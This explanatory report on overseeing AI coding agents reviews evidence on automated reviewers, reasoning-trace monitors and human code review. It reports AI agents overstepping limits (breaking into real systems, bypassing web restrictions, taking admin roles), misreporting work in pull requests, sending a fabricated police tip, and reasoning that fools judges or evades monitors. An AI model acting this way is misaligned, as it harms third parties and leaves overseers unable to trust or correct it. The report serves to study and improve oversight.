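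Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not defend against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't review actions. They say these risks call for other kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of reasoning traces. OpenAI had already built a separate system for this. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), it reviews the reasoning and tool use of the company's own coding agents after each session and sends suspicious cases to people.

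### Giving the reviewer more facts

Both companies have improved reviewers by giving them evidence that the agent didn't write. By August 2026, Anthropic had begun showing Claude Code's reviewer whether code was being uploaded to a public or private destination, and what uncommitted work a command might discard. After changes of this kind, the reviewer missed 7 per cent of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, down from 12 per cent.

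It still matters which facts the reviewer receives. Git's ordinary status report lists changed and new files, but by default it omits files on the ignore list. A reviewer that received this report before the deletion would not learn about `measurements`, whereas a dry run would list it.

Code review gives a similar result. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, compared an automated reviewer that saw only a diff with one that could read the whole project and run its code. The reviewer with more access caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. If it had only been more suspicious, it would have raised more false alarms too, so the extra evidence must have helped it tell real problems from false ones.

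OpenAI deliberately lets this reviewer miss some problems so that people will trust its comments. Trębacz and colleagues want it to report findings for which the following quantity is large:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a finding has a 70 per cent chance of being correct and would save an hour if it is. Checking it takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. Reporting it saves 42 − 10 − 6 = 26 minutes on average. If the chance is only 20 per cent, reporting it loses 14 minutes on average (12 − 10 − 16 = −14). A flaw that could destroy a company's data would do so much damage that even a finding that is unlikely to be correct is worth reporting.

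### Changing nothing but the reasoning

Anthropic's comparison changed two things at once, whereas *Gaming the Judge* (2026) changed only the agent's reasoning. The researchers collected 800 records of agents using websites, each with the agent's actions, screenshots and step-by-step reasoning. They rewrote the reasoning to make the agent look more successful. Nine models then judged whether the agent had completed its task.

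In one record, the user wanted a hotel package from 30 March and the agent selected 31 March. The judge identified the wrong date and marked the task a failure when it was given the original reasoning. It marked the task a success when given the rewritten reasoning, although the wrong click was still in the record.

The headline result is that rewriting raised false approvals by "up to 90%", which is a relative increase. For GPT-4o, the most effective kind of rewriting raised the share of failed tasks judged successful by about 27 percentage points, from roughly 29 to 56 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini were much less affected, but Pixtral-12B was affected even more. The researchers then warned the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning:

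| Judge | Rise in false approvals | Rise with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |

The warning helped every judge in the table, but it also made judges reject more of the tasks that agents had actually completed. In *Gaming the Judge*, the judges with the fewest false approvals also recognised the fewest genuine successes. Such a warning may therefore make a judge stricter without making it better at telling success from failure.

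Removing the reasoning had a similar drawback. It protected the judges from misleading text, but some recognised fewer genuine successes even when the original reasoning was honest. The drop was about 13 points for o4-mini. The researchers think the judges struggled to interpret the actions without the reasoning. A web agent's record may show only that it typed something into box 1604, which means little unless the agent explains that this is the search box. Shell commands are easier to understand without explanation, which may be one reason Anthropic's reviewer did better without the agent's prose.

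Clearer evidence about the effects also reduced the harm. When GPT-4o received written descriptions of the screenshots, the same rewriting raised false approvals by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 when it received the images. The increase was still large, so difficulty reading images explains only part of the problem.

The nine judges decided whether a task had succeeded, not whether an action was safe. They all date from 2024 or 2025, and the least affected were among those with stronger visual reasoning, so today's models may resist misleading text better. But a more recent case suggests that some models can still be misled this way.

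In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises that should have had no internet access. It later tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that read reasoning traces would have caught all of them except the one involving Claude Mythos 5. That model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to judge that nobody was being harmed. Claude Code's reviewer, which doesn't receive the model's reasoning, would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

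Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool outputs from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. The missing context included more than the agent's reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that reasoning, but the result fits the finding that an agent's own account can distort how a model reads the evidence.

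### Final replies and the steps behind them

A reviewer who ignores the agent's reasoning can still look at too little. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk where an agent must check a customer's eligibility before issuing a refund. A scripted agent handled 100 cases correctly. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty versions, each with a single fault, such as skipping the eligibility check.

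One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Another used the same model but saw every step and had instructions to check each one. To find out whether a judge was really detecting faults, Mohammadi compared each faulty case with the correct case it came from:

discrimination = share of faulty cases flagged − share of their correct versions flagged

| Cases | Number | Flagged from the reply | Discrimination from the reply | Flagged from the steps |
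|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reply, right outcome | 125 | 43% | 0 | 100% |
| Same reply, wrong outcome | 75 | 73% | 0 | 100% |
| Changed reply, right outcome | 50 | 50% | 16 points | 18% |
| Changed reply, wrong outcome | 50 | 100% | 66 points | 96% |
| No fault | 100 | 33% | n/a | 0% |

The judge of replies flagged 73 per cent of the cases in the second row, but it flagged the correct versions just as often because the reply was the same in both. Without that comparison, an evaluator would mistake the judge's general tendency to flag replies for an ability to detect the faulty cases.

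Mohammadi calls this an "outcome" judge, as is common in research on AI judges, but a final reply is part of the agent's account. Someone who looked at the payment system would have found all 125 wrong outcomes but missed the 175 faults that left the refund or referral correct, including skipped checks on customers who turned out to be eligible. An agent that skips the check will eventually pay someone who isn't eligible, so an overseer has good reason to care about such faults before they cause a loss.

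The judge of steps usually missed faults that added an invented promise to the reply. It flagged one of the four invented sentences every time, but flagged the other three only once in 42 cases.

The reviewer's instructions also mattered. Mohammadi showed the same model every step. Its discrimination on faults that left the reply unchanged was 69 points when it was asked only about the reply, and 100 when it had to check each step. Human code reviewers also found more flaws when told what to look for.

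This is strong evidence for giving reviewers a record of the agent's actions. It is weaker evidence for showing them the agent's reasoning, because the steps included both the agent's thoughts and its tool calls, and Mohammadi didn't test the two separately. The faults were also artificial, and both judges used a fairly small model. An even smaller model wrongly flagged every correct case.

### Intentions that leave no mark on the action

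The case for reading traces is that they can reveal things the actions don't. According to Mohammadi's summary, early work by Baker and colleagues in 2025 found that monitors that read a model's chain of thought can far outperform those that see only its actions and outputs.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an explanation. Developers reward a model for its final answer and usually don't grade its reasoning directly, so the model may learn to keep signs of bad intent out of its answer but not out of its reasoning.

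This advantage depends on how developers train the model. Davies and Bearman, citing Baker and colleagues, warn that penalising particular content in a reasoning trace can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. The trace would then show the monitor fewer signs of trouble, even though the agent was no safer.

Later studies also found that traces helped. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), monitors did better with the trace when an agent's reasoning revealed a hidden task that its tool calls did not. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that monitors limited to actions did much worse than monitors that read traces. Some of its tests concerned whether a hint in the question had influenced the model's answer. In several examples, the model explicitly connected the hint to its answer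 in the trace but not in the final answer. The models were small research models, and the researchers picked the examples as illustrations.

OpenAI built on *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues, to measure this advantage in its own models. Its tests compare a monitor that sees only actions, one that sees only the trace, and one that sees both. Davies and Bearman want every leading developer to publish this comparison. They use "uplift" to mean the improvement from seeing both rather than actions alone. If a monitor catches 60 per cent of harmful behaviour from actions and 80 per cent from actions and traces together, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

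Uplift can fall because the traces have become less informative, which would be bad news, or because monitors have become better at judging actions, which would be good news. The detection rates with and without the reasoning are therefore as important as the difference between them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some comparison of this kind, but Davies and Bearman found that their tests differ too much for the results to be compared directly.

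Traces also fail to reveal some misbehaviour. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained with rewards they could earn through behaviour the developers didn't want. Monitors mostly failed by missing this behaviour, because the trace appeared consistent with the intended task. Using a stronger monitor raised average scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on two measures of monitoring performance with a maximum of 1. The stronger monitor helped with programming tasks, where the trace often contained a draft solution to check, but not when the model was judging answers with a bias that its trace rarely mentioned.

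### Admissions and reassurances

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate admissions from reassurances. If an agent writes "I'll delete the failing test so that the suite passes", the overseer has strong evidence of a problem, because agents doing honest work rarely write such things. "This change is safe" is very weak evidence that the change is safe, because a careless, mistaken or dishonest agent could write it too.

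Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, and that a monitor wrongly sees an admission of harm in 1 in 1,000 safe traces. The table compares an agent whose traces reveal 30 per cent of its harmful actions with one whose traces reveal only 3 per cent:

| Harmful actions revealed by the trace | Risk after an admission | Risk after an innocent-looking trace |
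|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 0.07% |
| 3% | 2.9% | 0.097% |

Before anyone reads the trace, the risk is 0.1 per cent. For the more revealing agent, an admission multiplies the risk by about 230, while an innocent-looking trace reduces it by less than a third. For the less revealing agent, an admission is still a good reason to investigate, but an innocent-looking trace gives almost no reassurance.

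Newer models may be moving towards the second row. OpenAI says its tests of GPT-6 Astra indicate that models of this class could evade monitors that read traces. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors, and the company found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall. It still concludes that developers need ways to check models without relying on their traces.

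An apparent admission can also be a false alarm. A model may describe a harmful shortcut only to reject it, or may misunderstand its own situation. An overseer should therefore treat an admission as a reason to stop and check. The overseer should do the same when a trace reveals ignorance, for example by showing that the agent never looked at the ignored files.

Anthropic's account of the security incidents illustrates the other half of the asymmetry. Anthropic first reported that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. After a fuller investigation, the company said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

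Automated reviewers don't reliably make this distinction. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for vulnerabilities in code and gave them notes that appeared to come from a program-analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that a necessary safety check was present, and others were false alarms that one was missing. The false assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

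The models therefore checked alarms but accepted assurances, when the reverse would be safer. The notes came from a tool, not from an agent defending its own work, so models might be more sceptical of an agent. Instructions to be careful didn't reliably help. The instruction that worked best in the first round of tests failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, and then showing the reviewer which notes were false, raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant.

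One way to use the asymmetry is to separate the two kinds of review. One reviewer decides whether the action is acceptable without seeing the agent's prose. A second monitor reads the trace and can object to the action, but can't overturn a refusal. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary because the first can catch a harmful action even when the reasoning is innocent, and the second can catch harmful reasoning behind an action that looks innocent.

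Suppose the first reviewer misses 17 per cent of harmful actions and reading the trace reveals 30 per cent of those. The combined miss rate is then about 12 per cent. But if the agent's reasoning also causes one in ten of the harmful actions that the first reviewer caught to be approved, the combined miss rate rises to about 20 per cent, which is worse than the 17 per cent missed without reading the trace.

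Allowing the trace only to add objections also has a drawback. The web-agent experiment showed that honest reasoning can help a reviewer recognise good work, but under this rule it could never overturn a mistaken refusal of a harmless action. The user would have to do that instead, which Codex already allows to some extent. According to OpenAI, a user can approve one exact action that Auto-review has refused, and the reviewer then reconsiders it, taking that approval into account.

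A person could also judge the command and its predicted effect first, then read the agent's reasoning only for grounds to refuse. None of these experiments tested whether people can do this. It may be harder for them than for software, which can withhold the reasoning until the first decision is final.

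## Records, surveys and incidents from working systems

Software companies and code-hosting sites have records of far more approvals than any experiment has produced. The people who gave these approvals had real work at stake, but the records rarely show which approvals were mistakes.

### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. The company takes the second figure as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than commands. This is plausible because a plan describes the work in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts, when the user still has the goal in mind.

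But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to harm. A developer may want a different library or a smaller change. If 39 per cent of plans differed from what users wanted in such ways, and users rejected exactly those, the rejection rate would match Anthropic's figure even if users had missed every dangerous step. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, because there is no finished work to throw away.

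The two rates are hard to compare because a plan covers many actions. Suppose a user has an independent 3 per cent chance of refusing each prompt. Over a task with 16 prompts, the chance of refusing at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39 per cent. A user who reviewed the task command by command would then object to something in it as often as a user who reviewed one plan for the whole task.

Researchers could test whether people examine plans more closely than command prompts by putting the same harmful step into some of each. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers put one only into prompts. Until plans are tested too, the 39 per cent is evidence only that people readily disagree with what an agent intends to do. In the deletion described earlier, that readiness would help if the plan listed "Delete `measurements`", but not if it said "Remove leftover build files".

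Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command, and that another 43 per cent allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python script can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

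The 97 per cent figure therefore covers only the remaining prompts. Someone who writes a rule allowing Python approves every future Python script without seeing the reason for it or its effects. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so the automated reviewer still checks the commands they cover.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

A reduction in harm would be better evidence that a review method works than any approval rate. Anthropic looked for such a reduction in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7 for severity, and leaking the company's entire source code scores 10.

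Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode involved harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only the sessions that the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automatic ones. There would then be 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind.

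Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Even in a session with manual approval, the user may not have seen the harmful action, since so many users have standing rules. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these actions appeared in an approval prompt.

The grader may have been biased, because it was a model like the automated reviewer. If both miss the same problems, the grader would give low scores to some of the actions that the reviewer wrongly allowed. The result agrees with the tester experiment, but it is weaker evidence because the sessions were not randomly assigned.

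### Descriptions that don't match the change

Researchers can compare an agent's description of a pull request with the diff. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub that several other studies in this section also use. In 406 cases, or 1.7 per cent, the description was clearly inconsistent with the change.

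The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. Of these, 45.4 per cent claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, 22.0 per cent understated the scope of the change, and 18.8 per cent contained placeholder or boilerplate text. Understatement may be more dangerous for an overseer than claims of changes that weren't made, since people are poor at noticing what an explanation leaves out.

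To find the 406 cases, Gong and colleagues used a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The score has three parts. The first, scope, measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The second measures whether the agent changed the types of file that the description mentions, and the third measures whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A total below 0.61 counts as a clear mismatch. An otherwise perfect description therefore counts as a clear mismatch if it fails completely on file types, which gives 0.6, but not if it fails completely on scope, which gives 0.7.

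The score doesn't depend on what the code does when it runs. A disguised malicious patch could score very well if its description named the right files and discussed them at a suitable length. A low score isn't evidence of deception either, since an agent may describe work that it planned but failed to finish. The 1.7 per cent figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often agents deliberately mislead reviewers.

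The score is rough even as a measure of honest mistakes. When the researchers checked it against 600 descriptions they had labelled by hand, 74 per cent of the descriptions it flagged were clear mismatches, and it flagged only 55 per cent of all the clear mismatches. Yang and colleagues checked agents' final reports more closely and found faults in 37 per cent of them.

Maintainers, the people who run a project, accepted 28.3 per cent of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0 per cent of the others. This looks like good news about reviewers, who seem to notice when the description and the change disagree. The figures for each agent make it less clear:

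| Agent | Clear mismatches | Accepted if mismatched | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 of 682 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| All | 406 of 23,247 | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Copilot wrote 234 of the mismatched pull requests, more than half, and maintainers accepted only 8 of them. Excluding Copilot's pull requests, the acceptance rate is 62 per cent for mismatched pull requests and 82 per cent for the others, a gap of 20 points instead of 52.

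Some of Copilot's mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer can reject an empty pull request without detecting any false claim. Mismatched pull requests also received fewer reviews and comments than the others, whereas reviewers who had caught a false claim would probably have commented on it. Mismatched pull requests were still accepted less often after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the task type and the size of the change, so reviewers may have noticed some of the mismatches.

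People don't seem to write more accurate pull request descriptions than agents do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people, using language models to measure how close each description was in meaning to its diff. The averages were 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people on one measure, and 0.83 and 0.78 on another. These scores mostly show that a description and a diff are about the same subject. "Adds a check on the user's age" and "Removes a check on the user's age" would probably get similar scores for the same diff.

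### Leaked credentials

A reviewer can spot a password or access key in a diff without the agent's account, because the credential is in the text. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) looked for such credentials and other security weaknesses in 4,022 pull requests by agents from AIDev, concentrating on risky files such as shell scripts and configuration files. They found 74 genuine credentials and report that automated and human review failed to detect 60 of them (81.1 per cent) before the code was merged.

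People added 67.6 per cent of the genuine secrets, and agents added the rest. A reviewer who checked only the agent's lines would have missed most of them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) likewise found hard-coded credentials in 0.9 per cent of agents' pull requests and 2.2 per cent of people's.

The 81.1 per cent is most safely read as the share of secrets that nobody reported in the review. In a chart on their poster about the study, Sakib and colleagues label the 60 undetected secrets "silently removed". If someone removed a secret without commenting on it, somebody may have noticed it, perhaps too late. On the poster, Sakib and colleagues also attribute all 14 reports to automated tools.

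False alarms may partly explain this. The researchers' own detector, which used two language models, produced 272 suspected secrets that they could label, and only 27 per cent were genuine. Reviewers who have seen many harmless strings that look like secrets may stop asking about them. To tell a working key from a dummy, someone has to find out what the key opens, which the diff doesn't show.

Sakib and colleagues suggest that developers may have become less vigilant. Their study can't show this because it has no comparable figure for secrets that reviewers missed before agents were introduced or in projects without agents.

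### Do reviewers relax as agents become familiar?

Two studies of AIDev reach different conclusions about this. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents in the first seven months of 2025, and split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8 per cent in the later half. (These rates are much lower than approval rates for permission prompts, partly because many GitHub reviews only leave comments.) Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

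The change seemed to be specific to agents. In the same projects, approval of agents' pull requests rose, while approval of people's fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June. Agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, so the rise wasn't due to their becoming smaller and easier to review.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause, because approvals rose while comments fell. But better code from the agents would produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find nothing wrong have nothing to comment on. All the main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. In their statistical models, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts somewhat against better code as the explanation. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to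 separate.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study of the same reviewers, also fits poorly with the habituation explanation. It measured how varied, specific and actionable their comments were. Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but none of these qualities declined steadily, and the average comment length barely changed, from 17.6 words to 17.5.

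The other study adds a comparison with projects that had no agents. Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, along with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. The calculation subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first:

effect of agents = (after − before, with agents) − (after − before, without agents)

If approvals rose from 60 to 70 per cent in both groups, the estimated effect of agents would be zero, although a study of the first group alone would have found a 10-point rise.

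Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in repositories where agents were active, but also in the other repositories. Awan concludes that wider changes in software development explain the shift better than the adoption of agents does. Coding effort stayed stable and testing improved slightly.

This seriously weakens the claim that reviewing agents' work caused the decline, though review still seems to have become less thorough everywhere. Developers in the comparison group may also have used AI tools that left no visible trace in the repository. If so, subtracting their change would hide part of AI's effect. Changes over months are also weak evidence about fatigue within a single day, such as the fall in refusals after 50 prompts in Anthropic's experiment. Neither study counted the flaws that reviewers missed.

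The only large effect Awan attributes to agents is that pull request descriptions became 76.8 per cent longer. Awan counts this as better documentation, and it may be, but it also gives reviewers much more of the submitter's account to read, and agents may have written some of the extra text.

Other records disagree about whether people are reviewing agents' work more or less. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, close to the rate for people's pull requests. But for 40.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests, only the developer who had set the agent to work examined the change. The equivalent figure for people's pull requests was 21.5 per cent. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on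 whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

The choice of average can matter as much. Suppose one account opens 900 pull requests and people review 10 per cent of them, while nine other developers open 100 between them and people review 80 per cent of each developer's. People then review 17 per cent of all the pull requests, but the average review rate across the ten contributors is 73 per cent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found this kind of difference in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Pull requests with signs of AI use received less human review than others, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of pull requests had the lowest review rates, below 30 per cent.

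A recorded approval may not come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology start-up where coding agents acted through employees' accounts and entered some approvals under a person's credentials. The company used its approval records as evidence that it complied with its own controls. Anyone studying such records from outside would count these approvals as human reviews.

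### What reviewers say they need

Surveys can't measure missed flaws either, but they do show what reviewers think they are judging. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI:

| Answer | For people's pull requests | For AI's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning through critical cases is sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
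| Would block approval while uncertainty remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership is a reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents also prioritized inspecting tests and running AI-written code themselves more, and were less willing to accept test coverage as enough evidence. In effect, they said they want to work out what an AI's change does before they approve it.

The row about ownership points to another difference between an agent's reasons and a colleague's. A reviewer who accepts a colleague's explanation can question that person when something breaks, and may know how reliable their past explanations were. An agent's explanation may be just as clear, but the person who submitted the change may not understand it well enough to answer questions. Rahman and colleagues call this an "evidence-ownership problem".

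People don't necessarily review as they say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled either human or AI. The label had no detectable effect on what they accepted, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. In the survey, 64.9 per cent of respondents said they initially trust AI's pull requests less, but by mid-2025 the reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* were approving agents' pull requests more readily than people's.

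LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood the AI-written changes they reviewed as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey.

Yet 82 per cent said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. When asked how well they understand this code, 58 per cent said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11 per cent said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. The 58 per cent understand what a change is for and trust that the code does it, which is close to approving a stated reason, even though they have read the diff.

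Only 18 per cent of respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the damage would spread if a change went wrong, and 22 per cent said their organisation tracks the defects that reach users. Without that record, a team can't tell whether its reviewers' lack of confidence is justified.

CodeRabbit benefits if companies believe people can't keep up with AI-written code, so its sponsorship is a reason for caution. Not all the results favor the company, though, since three-quarters of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, which adds to the human workload.

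### Three incidents

A single incident can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had planned for, but it can't show how common that failure is or whether another review method would work better overall. Public incidents are also a skewed sample. If a reviewer asks why a change needs network access and the author withdraws it, there is usually no news story, so cases where asking for reasons worked are easy to overlook, as are harms whose effects nobody noticed.

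In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz Utils, the compression program mentioned earlier, and found the backdoor. No AI agent was involved. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing mostly useful work on the project, and its maintainer had come to trust them enough to share control of it.

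The project believed that Jia Tan was an ordinary volunteer, and a long record of reasonable contributions supported that belief. Freund discovered the backdoor about five weeks after the first release that contained it, because it caused an unexpected slowdown. He wasn't reviewing xz Utils and hadn't set out to test it, so he might have noticed nothing if the backdoor had run faster. The case supports watching what software does, but a team can't count on someone happening to measure the harmful effect.

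The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows that overseers can approve a harmful action when they see its effects only as software displays them. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency after several people at the company approved a transaction. The signing software displayed a routine transfer, so the signers believed they were approving one, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. The harm came to light only when the money left, too late for anyone to refuse the transaction.

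The signers correctly judged the effect they were shown, but the thieves had tampered with the software that displayed it. The thieves didn't need to persuade the signers with an argument, because the display was itself a false claim about what the transaction would do. Weng's warning about misleading permission prompts describes the same gap between displayed and actual effects. A safer display would come from a separate device that reads the exact transaction and shows its consequences in a form the signer can understand.

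The third case comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude acting as an agent on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

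Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It added that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. The model had seen nobody. A reader couldn't have known that from the wording, and the blank contact fields were a better reason to doubt the tip.

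The tip reached the Philadelphia police on 18 July and went to a spam folder (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). Anthropic told the police about it 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). A record of the agent's actions can show that it submitted a form, but somebody has to read the record soon enough to act on it. If detectives had believed the tip, they could have spent weeks on a false lead.

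*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. An agent in those tests can no longer send a form to a real website, so nobody has to judge beforehand whether it should.

Investigators also need an intact record. In its September report on the more serious cases in which Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic wrote that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. An agent that did try could make later review of its logs much less reliable, unless other software kept the logs out of its reach.

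Anthropic has also described three harmful actions by Claude that an automated reviewer stopped inside the company. Such cases rarely become public. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, Claude was about to shut down training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, someone had asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

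The first and third actions had understandable purposes, which an agent could have explained honestly. The problem was visible from comparing where the report would go and what the role allowed with what the person had asked for. However, Anthropic chose these examples for an announcement promoting the reviewer, and they don't show how often it interrupts harmless work. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about one session in ten has included a refusal since mid-May, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those refusals were right.
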